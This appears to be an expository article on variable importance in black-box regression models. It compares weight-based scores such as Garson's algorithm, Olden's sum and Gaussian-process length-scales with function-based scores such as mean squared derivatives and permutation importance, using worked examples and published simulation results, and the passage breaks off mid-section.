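# Variable Importance for Black-Box Regression: Scoring a Model's Predictions or Its Parameters

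## What it means for a variable to matter to a fitted model

A regression model predicts a numerical response from a set of inputs, for example a patient's blood pressure from age, weight and medication. Training the model on data produces a fitted function f, which maps any combination of input values to a prediction. A variable importance score measures how much one input contributes to f. Analysts use these scores to check that a model relies on sensible inputs, to decide which measurements are worth collecting, and to form hypotheses about the process behind the data.

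There are two ways to score a variable's importance in a neural network, random forest or other black-box model, whose formula is too large to read. A parameter-space measure uses quantities inside the model, such as coefficients or weights. A function-space measure depends only on the fitted function and a distribution of inputs, and sometimes the observed response. The two give the same answer in the simplest regression model, so the difference is easy to overlook.

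### Linear regression as the baseline

Linear regression predicts with $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is a parameter stored in the model, and it is also the change in the prediction when $x_j$ increases by one unit. If the inputs are statistically independent and standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1), then $\beta_j^2$ is the prediction variance due to $x_j$, because $\mathrm{Var}(\beta_j X_j) = \beta_j^2$. With $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, for example, the predictions have variance 9 + 1 = 10, and $x_1$ accounts for 90% of it. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes the same interpretation in the study of computer simulations, where squared standardised coefficients are shares of the output variance and the sign of each coefficient gives the direction of the effect.

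Scores based on prediction error also agree. Replacing $x_j$ with an independent draw $X_j'$ from its own distribution changes the prediction by $\beta_j(X_j - X_j')$. The mean square of this change is $2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, which *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and it's Estimator* (Khan, Saarela and Kustra, 2023) gives as the rise in squared error. In the example, the scores are 18 and 2, the same nine-to-one ratio as before.

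Even here, the agreement is easily lost. Switching a temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its coefficient by 5/9 but changes no prediction, so the raw coefficient depends on the choice of units. Correlation between inputs is a bigger problem, because the slope then no longer corresponds to the variance share.

### Irrelevance as a property of the whole function

In a nonlinear model, an input can matter in one sense but not in another. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is positive for half the population and negative for the other half, and averages zero. The main effect of $x_1$, the prediction variance that remains after averaging over $x_2$, is also zero. But the total effect, which adds every interaction involving $x_1$, is 1, the entire variance of the predictions. The same is true of $x_2$, so an analyst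 who looked only at average slopes would discard both inputs, even though the predictions depend on both.

An input does not matter at all to a linear model if its coefficient is zero. For a general function f, Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, adopts the strict definition that f is constant in $x_j$ for all values of the other inputs, and calls this "a statement about a whole function rather than a single number". Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, require any measure to give such an input a score of zero. For smooth functions, the condition means that the partial derivative with respect to $x_j$ is zero everywhere, which is the hypothesis that *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019) tests.

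A zero derivative at one point does not show that a model ignores a variable. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the prediction is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

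The definition must also specify which values "all values of the other inputs" includes. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, count only input combinations that can occur. Suppose that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and that $f = x_1 - x_2$. Then $f$ depends on both inputs over the whole plane, but it is zero for every combination that can occur, so under this restriction it depends on neither.

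### Same function, different parameters

The main argument for scoring the function is that two parameter settings that compute the same function make the same predictions, so each input variable should have the same importance under both. Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement implementation invariance. Their reason is that a network with more degrees of freedom than it needs can represent one function in several ways, and the random starting point of training may determine which one results.

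Rescaling a network's weights can change a score based on them without changing any prediction. Suppose two hidden units compute $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with every weight equal to 1. Multiplying the weight into the first unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 leaves $f$ unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. But a score equal to the size of the input weights becomes ten times larger for $x_1$ than for $x_2$, even though $f$ is symmetric in the two. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many such transformations in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, including swapping hidden units along with their weights. In a two-layer network without nonlinearities, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers also preserves the predictions, so the first-layer weights alone determine very little about the function.

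Linear regression avoids this problem because each function has exactly one set of coefficients, provided the units are fixed and no input is a linear combination of the others. The problem can arise only when many parameter settings give the same function, and even then it depends on the score. For example, a score that multiplied the weights along each path through the small network would not change under the rescaling, since 10 × 0.1 = 1.

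An input's importance to the function f can be estimated reliably even when the data cannot determine a neural network's individual weights. Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, scores an input by the squared partial derivative of f with respect to that input, averaged over the observations. Liu proves that, under conditions on the size of the network, the estimate of this score converges to its true value at least as fast as the network converges to the true function.

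Invariance rules out some measures but does not determine which of the rest to use. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, Sundararajan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing up the change in prediction between (0, 0) and (1, 3). Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up derivatives along the straight line between the points and gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley value, an input's average added contribution over all orders in which inputs can be included, gives each input half. Both methods are invariant, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. Invariance is not compulsory, either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) allows that an attribution method may depend on the implementation, and an engineer who wants to know which connections to prune is asking about the implementation.

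The most obvious advantage of parameter scores is that they are available when training ends, whereas many function-space measures need thousands of further predictions. Cai makes this case for length-scales, the parameters that set how quickly a Gaussian process model varies along each input, noting that reading them off requires no separate selection algorithm and almost no extra code. Parameter scores also directly describe the model as built. In linear regression, they have a mature theory of significance tests, which researchers have had to rebuild for newer measures.

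### Some vocabulary

An analyst computes a post hoc measure after training, without changing how the model was trained. Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford (2023), in *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance*, contrast this with intrinsic interpretability, which comes from restricting the model to a structure whose parts already have a meaning. Measures can also be model-agnostic, meaning they work with any model that returns predictions, or model-specific, meaning they need access to the model's internals. This distinction is close to the one between function space and parameter space, but not identical. For example, a derivative is a property of the function, but the usual way to compute it exactly in a neural network is to work back through the layers, which requires access to the internals.

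A variable's importance can be global, across a whole population of inputs, or local, for a single observation. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives an example from models that estimate atmospheric composition from spectra. A global statement would be that estimates of carbon dioxide depend most on wavelengths around 4.3 micrometres. A local statement would concern the estimate for one observed spectrum. Some measures can be used either way, such as Liu's squared derivative, which is local at one point and becomes global when averaged.

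Few authors use the label "function space" for importance scores. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues come close when they describe fitting a Gaussian process as inference in a function space. Most papers use another name for the idea, usually "model-agnostic" or "implementation invariance".

### Four choices behind every function-space score

Deciding to score the function leaves most of the method unspecified. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods all simulate removing inputs, but differ in how they remove them, which model behaviour they track and how they summarise the result. For regression, it helps to divide these choices slightly differently.

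An analyst must first choose how to change the input. The change may be an infinitesimal step, as in a derivative, or a shift of fixed size. The analyst may instead set the input to a default value, or replace it with random draws and average over them. The analyst may also change one input at a time or, as with Shapley values, consider every subset of inputs.

The random values that replace an input can be drawn in two ways. Marginal sampling ignores the other inputs, while conditional sampling respects the input's dependence on them. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the function $f = x_1 - x_2$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and the response Y is standard normal and unrelated to either. The model always predicts zero, with a mean squared error of 1. Marginal draws for $x_1$ raise the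 error to 3, so the score is 2. Conditional draws change nothing, because $x_1$ must still equal $x_2$, and the score is 0. The marginal score comes entirely from extrapolation, which here means evaluating f at combinations of inputs that no observation contains. Training can produce a similar function. In the same paper, a linear model trained on simulated data contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two nearly identical inputs that were unrelated to the response.

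An importance score can compare either the model's predictions or its error before and after the change. Let $f = x_1$, with Y again independent of $x_1$ and both standard normal. All the variation in the predictions comes from $x_1$, so a prediction-based score is as high as it can be. Shuffling $x_1$ leaves the mean squared error unchanged at 2, so permutation importance is zero. Both scores are correct, because $x_1$ determines this model's predictions but does not improve their accuracy. For a model that has learned the true average response, Khan and colleagues show that the rise in squared error equals the mean squared change in the prediction.

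Finally, the analyst can hold the model fixed or retrain it. A refitting measure such as LOCO (leave one covariate out) drops the input, retrains the model, and records how much the error grows. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues that only a full refit can reliably assign zero importance to useless inputs, since replacing values inside a fixed function must raise the loss for any input the function uses. That is too strong, since the error in the last example stayed at 2. Zhu and Apley object to refitting because it takes a lot of computation and the result depends on how the extra models are trained. Strictly speaking, a refitting score describes the training procedure and the data rather than the single function f.

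| Measure | Change to the input | Source of replacements | What is compared | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared derivative | Infinitesimal step | None | Prediction | No |
| Permutation importance | Shuffled across observations | Marginal | Error | No |
| Conditional permutation importance | Redrawn given the other inputs | Conditional | Error | No |
| SHAP (Shapley values for one prediction) | Averaged out, over subsets | Marginal or conditional | Prediction | No |
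| SAGE (Shapley values for overall error) | Averaged out, over subsets | Marginal or conditional | Error | No |
| LOCO | Dropped before training | None | Error | Yes |

These choices change results on ordinary data. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 inputs over 731 days, and it explained 90% of the variance in the test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six inputs, but in different orders. Which order is right depends on what the inputs are supposed to be important to.

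### Important to this model, to any model, or in the world

A variable importance score can have three different targets, and a score designed for one can be badly wrong for another. Zhu and Apley take the fitted function f as given and study how each input affects its predictions. If f is a poor model, its importance scores will mislead anyone who reads them as facts about the data, but in their view the fault lies with f.

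A second target is importance to the best possible predictor, which *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines by comparing the best prediction function that uses all inputs with the best one that lacks the input being scored. This definition does not depend on any particular fitted model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide the distance between this quantity and a computed score into model error, which arises because the fitted function is not the best possible one, and estimation error, which arises because the analyst evaluates it on a finite sample. A larger evaluation sample shrinks only the estimation error. Which predictor is best also depends on the loss function. Under squared error, for example, an input that affects only the spread of the response, and never its average, is useless to the best predictor.

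The remaining target is the input's causal effect, or how the response would change if someone intervened on the input. Khan and colleagues show that permutation importance can measure this effect when the function is the true average response given the inputs, the other inputs account for all confounding, and every level of the input is possible at every value of the others. For a treatment that people either receive or do not, the score is the variance of the treatment multiplied by a sum of average squared treatment effects. Because the effects are squared, a drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally gets a positive score, although its average effect is zero.

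Observational data seldom meet those conditions. Zhu and Apley use the example of scurvy, which citrus fruit prevented but boiled citrus juice did not. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption would rank citrus highly and leave out vitamin C, which boiling degrades. If vitamin C were added, citrus might drop out of the fitted function and score zero, as it should under the function-level definition of irrelevance, even though eating fresh lemons would still protect a sailor.

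## Neural networks: connection weights against derivatives of the output

Linear regression stores one coefficient for each input, but a neural network stores many weights for each input. With one hidden layer, it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_h a_h\,\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{hj}x_j + b_h\Big).$$

Each hidden unit $h$ forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant $b_h$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$, such as ReLU. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight $a_h$ and adds up the products. With 20 hidden units, every input has 20 weights, and the effect of each also depends on its unit's output weight. A parameter-space measure must combine all these numbers into one score, whereas a derivative-based measure uses only how fast the prediction changes with the input.

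### Garson's algorithm and Olden's sum

Garson's algorithm (1991) divides each hidden unit's importance among the inputs. Its rationale, according to *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, is that inputs with larger weights send stronger signals through the network. The algorithm divides the absolute weight from each input into a hidden unit by the sum of the absolute weights into that unit. It then multiplies these shares by the absolute value of the unit's output weight, adds up the results for each input over all hidden units, and rescales the totals to sum to 100%.

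Suppose unit A has weights of 3 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, and an output weight of 2. Unit B has a weight of 1 from each input and an output weight of −1. Based on absolute weights, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have shares of 75% and 25% in unit A and 50% each in unit B. Multiplying these shares by the absolute output weights, 2 and 1, and adding across units gives totals of 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so Garson's scores are 67% and 33%.

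Olden's measure, or the connection-weight approach, keeps the signs of the weights. It multiplies each input weight by the output weight of the same hidden unit and sums the products, $O_j = \sum_h w_{hj}a_h$. In the same network, $O_1 = 3 \times 2 - 1 = 5$ and $O_2 = -2 - 1 = -3$. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* chose this method to study gene activity and blood pressure because it shows the direction of each effect and extends to several hidden layers. The paper also notes that no method is a gold standard. If the activation function is linear, the sums are the coefficients of a linear model. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* uses this correspondence to help chemists move from linear models to neural networks.

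Researchers use two different formulas under Garson's name. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* multiplies by the output weights after computing the shares, as above. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* puts the output weight inside each share, in both the numerator and the denominator. The output weight then cancels, so the scores depend only on the input weights. In the example, the scores change only slightly, to 62.5% and 37.5%, but they can change much more in other cases.

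Small networks for which the correct answer is obvious show where each formula fails. In the table below, the two inputs are independent and symmetric about zero. Each cell gives the score of $x_1$, then that of $x_2$. The last column is the squared partial derivative of $f$, averaged over input values.

| Network | Garson, output weights kept | Garson, output weights cancelled | Olden's sum | Mean squared derivative |
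|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.1 ReLU(10x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 9%, 91% | 50%, 50% | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁) + 0.01 ReLU(x₂) | 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 1, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.00005 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂) | 33%, 67% | 33%, 67% | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + 0.1 ReLU(x₂) | 95%, 5% | 67%, 33% | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0.005 |

The second network is a rescaled version of the first and computes the same function. Garson's algorithm with the output weights kept scores $x_1$ too low there, because $x_1$ still has 100% of its unit but the unit now counts for a tenth as much. Cancelling the output weights fixes this, but a unit that hardly affects the prediction then counts as much as any other. With the output weights cancelled, splitting ReLU($x_1$) into two copies, each with half the output weight, would also raise the score of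 $x_1$ from 50% to 67% without changing any prediction. Neither version is a function-space measure, because each can give different scores to networks that compute the same function.

Olden's sum $O_j$ gives sensible answers in the first four rows. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constants $b_h$, it depends only on the function the network computes. Each hidden unit is active at exactly one of the points $x$ and $-x$ (apart from points on the boundary), so the derivatives of $f$ with respect to $x_j$ at the two points add up to $O_j$. When the inputs are symmetric about zero, $O_j$ is therefore twice the average slope of $f$ in $x_j$.

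An average slope can be zero for an input that matters. In the last row, ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$) equals |x|. Its input weights are 1 and −1 and its output weights are both 1, so Olden's sum is zero. The slope is −1 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, so the mean squared derivative is 1. Garson's algorithm detects the input because it ignores signs, but for the same reason it gives a third of the importance to $x_1$ in the fourth row, where two units cancel exactly. Those units are active for the same inputs, while the two units in |x| are active for inputs of opposite sign. Neither Garson's algorithm nor Olden's sum accounts for when a unit is active.

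### The ecological comparison

Ecologists were early users of these scores, and in 2003 the journal *Ecological Modelling* published a comparison of eight methods on a real dataset. Nobody knew the true importance of the inputs, so the comparison could not show which method was right. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, repeated the comparison with Monte Carlo data simulated from relationships they had defined. They measured how closely each method's ranking of the inputs matched the true ranking. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the other methods identified only the first few or none. Garson's algorithm, then the most popular method in ecology, performed worst.

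These results are good evidence against Garson's algorithm, but their support for connection weights depends on the shape of the simulated relationships. An average slope ranks inputs well when the response mainly rises or mainly falls with each input, as in a linear relationship, so data of that kind cannot reveal the failure on |x|. Connection weights may not be as accurate for, say, a species that thrives at moderate temperatures and declines at higher and lower ones.

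*An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen, 2007) proposes an alternative that does not use the weights. The method randomises one input at a time and measures how much that input contributes to the network's predictive ability, much as permutation importance does. Garson's algorithm has nevertheless stayed in use. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* applies it to a survey of residents and cites the fact that it needs no further training as the algorithm's main advantage.

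### The mean squared derivative and its uncertainty

Squaring the slope before averaging it prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. The resulting measure is

$$\Psi_j = E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2\Big],$$

which an analyst estimates by averaging over the $n$ observations. Liu used this score for deep networks. In a linear model it equals $\beta_j^2$, so it depends on the units of the input in the same way, and analysts usually standardise the inputs first.

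The score can also exaggerate small, rapid fluctuations. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) constructs $f = \frac{1}{n}\cos(n^2x_1) + x_2$ for a different purpose, but the function also illustrates this problem. With $n = 10$ and $x_1$ uniform between −π and π, the cosine term never exceeds 0.1 in size, yet its mean squared derivative is 50, compared with 1 for $x_2$.

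A single score also doesn't show how well the data determine it. Deng, Coker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees*, obtain a posterior distribution for the score, which is a probability distribution that reflects the uncertainty left after seeing the data. They write the trained model as $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top\beta$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features and $\beta$ a list of coefficients. For a neural network, the features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. With the features fixed, this is Bayesian linear regression. If the prior for $\beta$ and the noise are both normal, the posterior for $\beta$ is also normal, and its mean and covariance have exact formulas.

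The derivative of $f$ is also linear in $\beta$, because differentiation acts only on the features. The score is therefore a quadratic function of $\beta$,

$$\psi_j = \frac{1}{n}\,\beta^\top G_j\,\beta,$$

where $G_j$ contains the products of the features' derivatives, summed over the observations. Its posterior is a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. In practice, the analyst draws many values of $\beta$, computes $\psi_j$ for each and reports, for example, the probability that it exceeds some threshold.

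The posterior mean of the score is higher than the score of the average function. Suppose a model has a single linear feature, and the posterior for its slope has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.4. The posterior mean of the squared slope is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from uncertainty about the slope. The posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves, such as the hidden weights of a network, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

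### What the consistency theorem assumes

Deng and colleagues extend Liu's convergence result beyond neural networks, proving that the posterior for the score concentrates on the true value as the data grow. They assume that the model's predictions converge to the true function and that the noise is normal with constant variance. They also assume that differentiation is bounded, meaning that the mean square of a function's derivative is at most a fixed multiple of the function's mean square.

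This last condition excludes cases like the cosine example, in which $x_2$ alone approximates $f$ almost perfectly as $n$ grows, while the error in the derivative grows without limit. A limit on the slope of $f$ is not enough to guarantee the condition, although Deng and colleagues argue that it is. The slope of $\frac{1}{n}\cos(nx_1)$ never exceeds 1, and the function shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, yet its mean squared derivative stays at about 0.5. The condition holds for a fixed, finite set of features but may fail for a growing set.

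The claimed speed of convergence is also doubtful. The proof bounds the difference between two squared slopes by the square of the difference between the slopes. If the true slope is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, the squares differ by 0.21, but the squared difference is 0.01. A valid inequality still gives convergence under the same assumptions, but for inputs that matter it guarantees only the square root of the stated rate.

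A further theorem shows that the score is approximately normal in large samples if the model's complexity grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. For an irrelevant input, the variance in this approximation is zero, so the theorem does not provide a test for irrelevance.

### Extending derivatives to trees

A decision tree splits the input space into regions and predicts a constant in each. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the splits, so the mean squared derivative would be zero for every input. Deng and colleagues treat membership of each region as a feature and replace each hard split with a smooth curve,

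$$1(x > a) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(x-a)}}.$$

For a region with several conditions, they multiply the curves together. For a binary input, they replace the derivative with the squared difference between the predictions at 1 and 0.

The constant $c$ controls how sharp the curve is. Deng and colleagues use $c = 1$ for continuous inputs, so the curve climbs from 12% to 88% of the step over four units. For a standardised input, that is four standard deviations, which covers most of the data. The score therefore describes a much smoother function than the forest that makes the predictions.

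The smoothed function also depends on how the tree is built. Suppose one tree splits at $x = 2$, predicting 0 below and 1 above. Another splits at $x = 1$ and then splits the upper branch at $x = 2$, predicting 0, 0 and 1. The trees make the same predictions, but at $x = 2$ their smoothed versions give 0.50 and 0.37. So for trees the method is not strictly a function-space measure, although it comes much closer than counting splits.

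### How well the scores recover known inputs

Deng and colleagues tested the method in 320 simulated scenarios, which combined five sources of inputs, four true functions, four sample sizes and four numbers of inputs. Two sources were synthetic, and the other three were US census records, data on heart disease patients in Cleveland and data on heart attack patients in Krasnoyarsk. Because nobody knows which of these real inputs are causal, the researchers simulated the response from five chosen inputs and checked whether each method ranked those five above the rest.

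They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen causal input scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares two scores for the same random forests, with 100 inputs and a moderately rough nonlinear function. The impurity score of an input is the reduction in training error from the splits that use it.

| Inputs | Sample sizes | Squared derivative (smallest, largest sample) | Impurity (smallest, largest sample) |
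|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all continuous | 100 and 1,000 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.68, 1.00 |
| Synthetic, some binary | 100 and 1,000 | 0.80, 0.99 | 0.72, 1.00 |
| Census | 100 and 1,000 | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| Heart disease | 50 and 257 | 0.71, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.45 |
| Heart attack | 100 and 1,000 | 0.86, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.73 |

The derivative score has a clear advantage on the three real data sets, where the inputs are correlated and many are categorical, but none when the inputs are independent and continuous. Both scores use the same trees, so better tree-building cannot explain the advantage. The special treatment of binary inputs may explain part of it.

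No method did best in every test. With 1,000 observations, an additive model scored by its derivatives did better than the forest on the census inputs (0.86) and the heart attack inputs (0.89). In an earlier version of the paper, Deng and colleagues report that BART did better than the derivative score on the census and heart disease data when there were only 25 or 50 inputs. BART is a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees and scores inputs by how often the trees use them.

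Deng and colleagues also conclude that models with better predictions generally give better importance scores, as their theorem would suggest, but this holds only for models that use the same score. On the census inputs with 1,000 observations, BART had a lower test error than the forest (0.28 against 0.96) but also a lower AUROC (0.70 against 0.81).

The method also gave plausible results for a real response variable, the developmental scores of infants in Bangladesh. Deng and colleagues found that it ranked fibre, fat and protein intake highly, scored arsenic, manganese and lead lower, and put sex and hospital location last. The linear models, by contrast, gave hospital location a large effect. These rankings are weaker evidence than the simulations because the only check on them is earlier research on nutrition and toxins.

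### When training ties the weights to the derivatives

Derivatives can also show which combinations of inputs matter. The average gradient outer product is the matrix

$$A_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the list of partial derivatives. Its diagonal entries are the mean squared derivatives $\psi_j$. The off-diagonal entries record whether the slopes in two inputs tend to move together. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, every entry is 1, because only the sum of the inputs matters. For $f = |x_1| + |x_2|$ with independent, symmetric inputs, the diagonal is the same but the off-diagonal entries average zero.

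In trained networks, the matrix $A_f$ is often closely related to the first-layer weights. If $W$ is the matrix of those weights, each diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ is the sum of the squared weights from one input. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz, the hypothesis that $W^\top W$ is proportional to some power of $A_f$ after training. They found this pattern in several kinds of network, including transformers.

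Rescaling a ReLU unit changes $W^\top W$ but not $A_f$, so the ansatz cannot hold for every choice of weights and has to come from training. In the smallest linear network, $f = awx$, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w^2 - a^2$ constant, so weights that start equal in size stay equal. The slope $aw$ then has size $w^2$, so the square root of the squared slope is the squared first-layer weight. With $L$ layers of equal weights, the squared slope is $w^{2L}$ and the required power is $1/L$. Tansley and colleagues prove the matrix version of this result for linear networks of any depth, extending an earlier proof for two layers. When such a network has a single output, the sum of squared weights from each input is proportional to $\beta_j^2$.

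Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, can correct layers that start out unbalanced. Tansley and colleagues show that the mismatch between $W^\top W$ and the power of $A_f$ then disappears exponentially fast. In the rescaled ReLU unit, weights of 10 and 0.1 compute the same function as weights of 1 and 1, but their squares sum to 100.01 rather than 2, so weight decay pushes the weights towards the balanced pair.

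Tansley and colleagues checked the theory on networks with several linear layers followed by a ReLU layer. The networks learned from 2,048 observations of a function that had 20 inputs but varied in only five directions. The match for the linear layers was best at the predicted power, $1/L$, when the layers started out balanced or when there was enough weight decay. Deeper networks took longer to reach it. In one five-layer network, the cosine similarity between the two matrices, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it. Because the similarity was already so high before training, a value of 0.9 is weak evidence that training has linked the weights to the function.

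The ansatz can fail in nonlinear networks even when the fit is perfect. Tansley and colleagues give the example of ReLU($x_1$) + ReLU($x_2$), with all nonzero weights equal to 1. $W^\top W$ has zeros off the diagonal, but $A_f$ does not, because both slopes are 1 whenever both inputs are positive. No power of $A_f$ removes these entries. Each matrix has equal diagonal entries, so the ranking of the inputs is unaffected. Tansley and colleagues also show that adding a hidden unit with input weights of 1 and 1 and an output weight of 0 makes the two matrices proportional. That unit does not change any prediction, so agreement between the matrices need not mean that the weights describe what the network does.

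*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) replaces the ansatz with a result derived from first principles for networks trained with weight decay. Once training has converged, the pull of weight decay on a weight matrix exactly balances the gradient of the loss. For the first layer, with half the squared error as the loss and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, this balance implies

$$\lambda\sum_h w_{hj}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_i)\,x_{ij}.$$

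The right-hand side depends only on the fitted function and the training data. At convergence, the sum of squared weights is therefore a function-space measure, but it differs from $\Psi_j$ because it also involves the prediction errors and the values of the input. This need not hold if training stops early or uses no weight decay. An analyst can compute the derivatives directly, with one backward pass per observation.

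Researchers also use the link in the other direction, to give models without hidden layers some of a neural network's ability to select inputs. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) states the ansatz more cautiously, as a high correlation, and applies it to kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between observations. The method computes $A_f$ from the fitted function and uses this matrix to transform the inputs. An input whose derivative is zero at every observation drops out, and inputs with large derivatives count for more.

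## Gaussian processes: length-scales against predictions

A Gaussian process model has far fewer parameters than a neural network, and one of them seems to measure importance directly. The model starts from a prior distribution over functions and updates it with the data. Under the prior, the values of f at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and a kernel gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel with a separate length-scale $\ell_j$ for each input,

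$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x_j')^2}{\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how much f varies overall. The length-scale $\ell_j$ sets how far $x_j$ must move before f takes an almost unrelated value. The correlation between the old and new values of f is 0.61 after a move of $\ell_j$ and 0.01 after a move of $3\ell_j$.

For $n$ observations with responses $y$ and noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the updated distribution of f has mean

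$$\bar f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs and $k(x)$ those between $x$ and the training inputs. This posterior mean is the fitted function. The model also gives a variance for each prediction, which grows away from the data.

When $\ell_j$ is very large, $x_j$ has almost no effect on the kernel and $\bar f$ is nearly flat in that direction. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) therefore uses $1/\ell_j$ as the relevance of $x_j$. Cai traces the idea to David MacKay, who gave each input's weights in a neural network their own prior variance and won a 1993 energy-forecasting competition with about 150 entrants. Radford Neal then showed that a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows, and researchers applied ARD to Gaussian processes.

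### Why irrelevant inputs get long length-scales

Analysts usually choose the length-scales by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed responses after averaging over every function in the prior. With $K_y = K + \sigma_n^2 I$, its logarithm is

$$\log p(y) = -\frac{1}{2} y^\top K_y^{-1} y - \frac{1}{2}\log |K_y| - \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term measures fit. The second penalizes flexibility, because the determinant is larger when the prior allows more varied sets of responses.

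For example, suppose two observations differ only in $x_j$, with $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.1$. A very short length-scale makes the two function values independent, and a very long one makes them equal. If both responses are 1, the log marginal likelihood (without the constant) is −1.00 for the short length-scale and 0.30 for the long one. About two thirds of this gain comes from the smaller determinant. If the responses are 1 and −1, the values are −1.00 and −9.22, which strongly favours the short length-scale. When $x_j$ is irrelevant, the response does not change systematically with it, and the determinant penalty pushes $\ell_j$ upwards.

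Cai demonstrates this with 120 observations of a response that depends on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$. The fitted length-scales were about 1.7 for $x_1$ and 140 for $x_2$. With these values, two points 5 units apart have a correlation of 0.01 if they differ only in $x_1$ and 0.999 if they differ only in $x_2$. Fitting the length-scales to the data was therefore enough to make the function almost flat in $x_2$.

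The length-scale of an irrelevant input does not reach infinity in practice. The derivative of the kernel with respect to $\ell_j$ shrinks like $1/\ell_j^3$, so the gradient becomes negligible and the optimiser stops at a large finite value. ARD therefore ranks the inputs, but the analyst has to choose the cutoff. One solution is to add an artificial input known to be irrelevant and keep only the inputs that score clearly above it.

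### Fast variation and large effects

Under the prior, moving $x_j$ by a distance $\delta$ changes f by an expected square of

$$2\sigma_f^2\Big(1 - e^{-\delta^2/2\ell_j^2}\Big).$$

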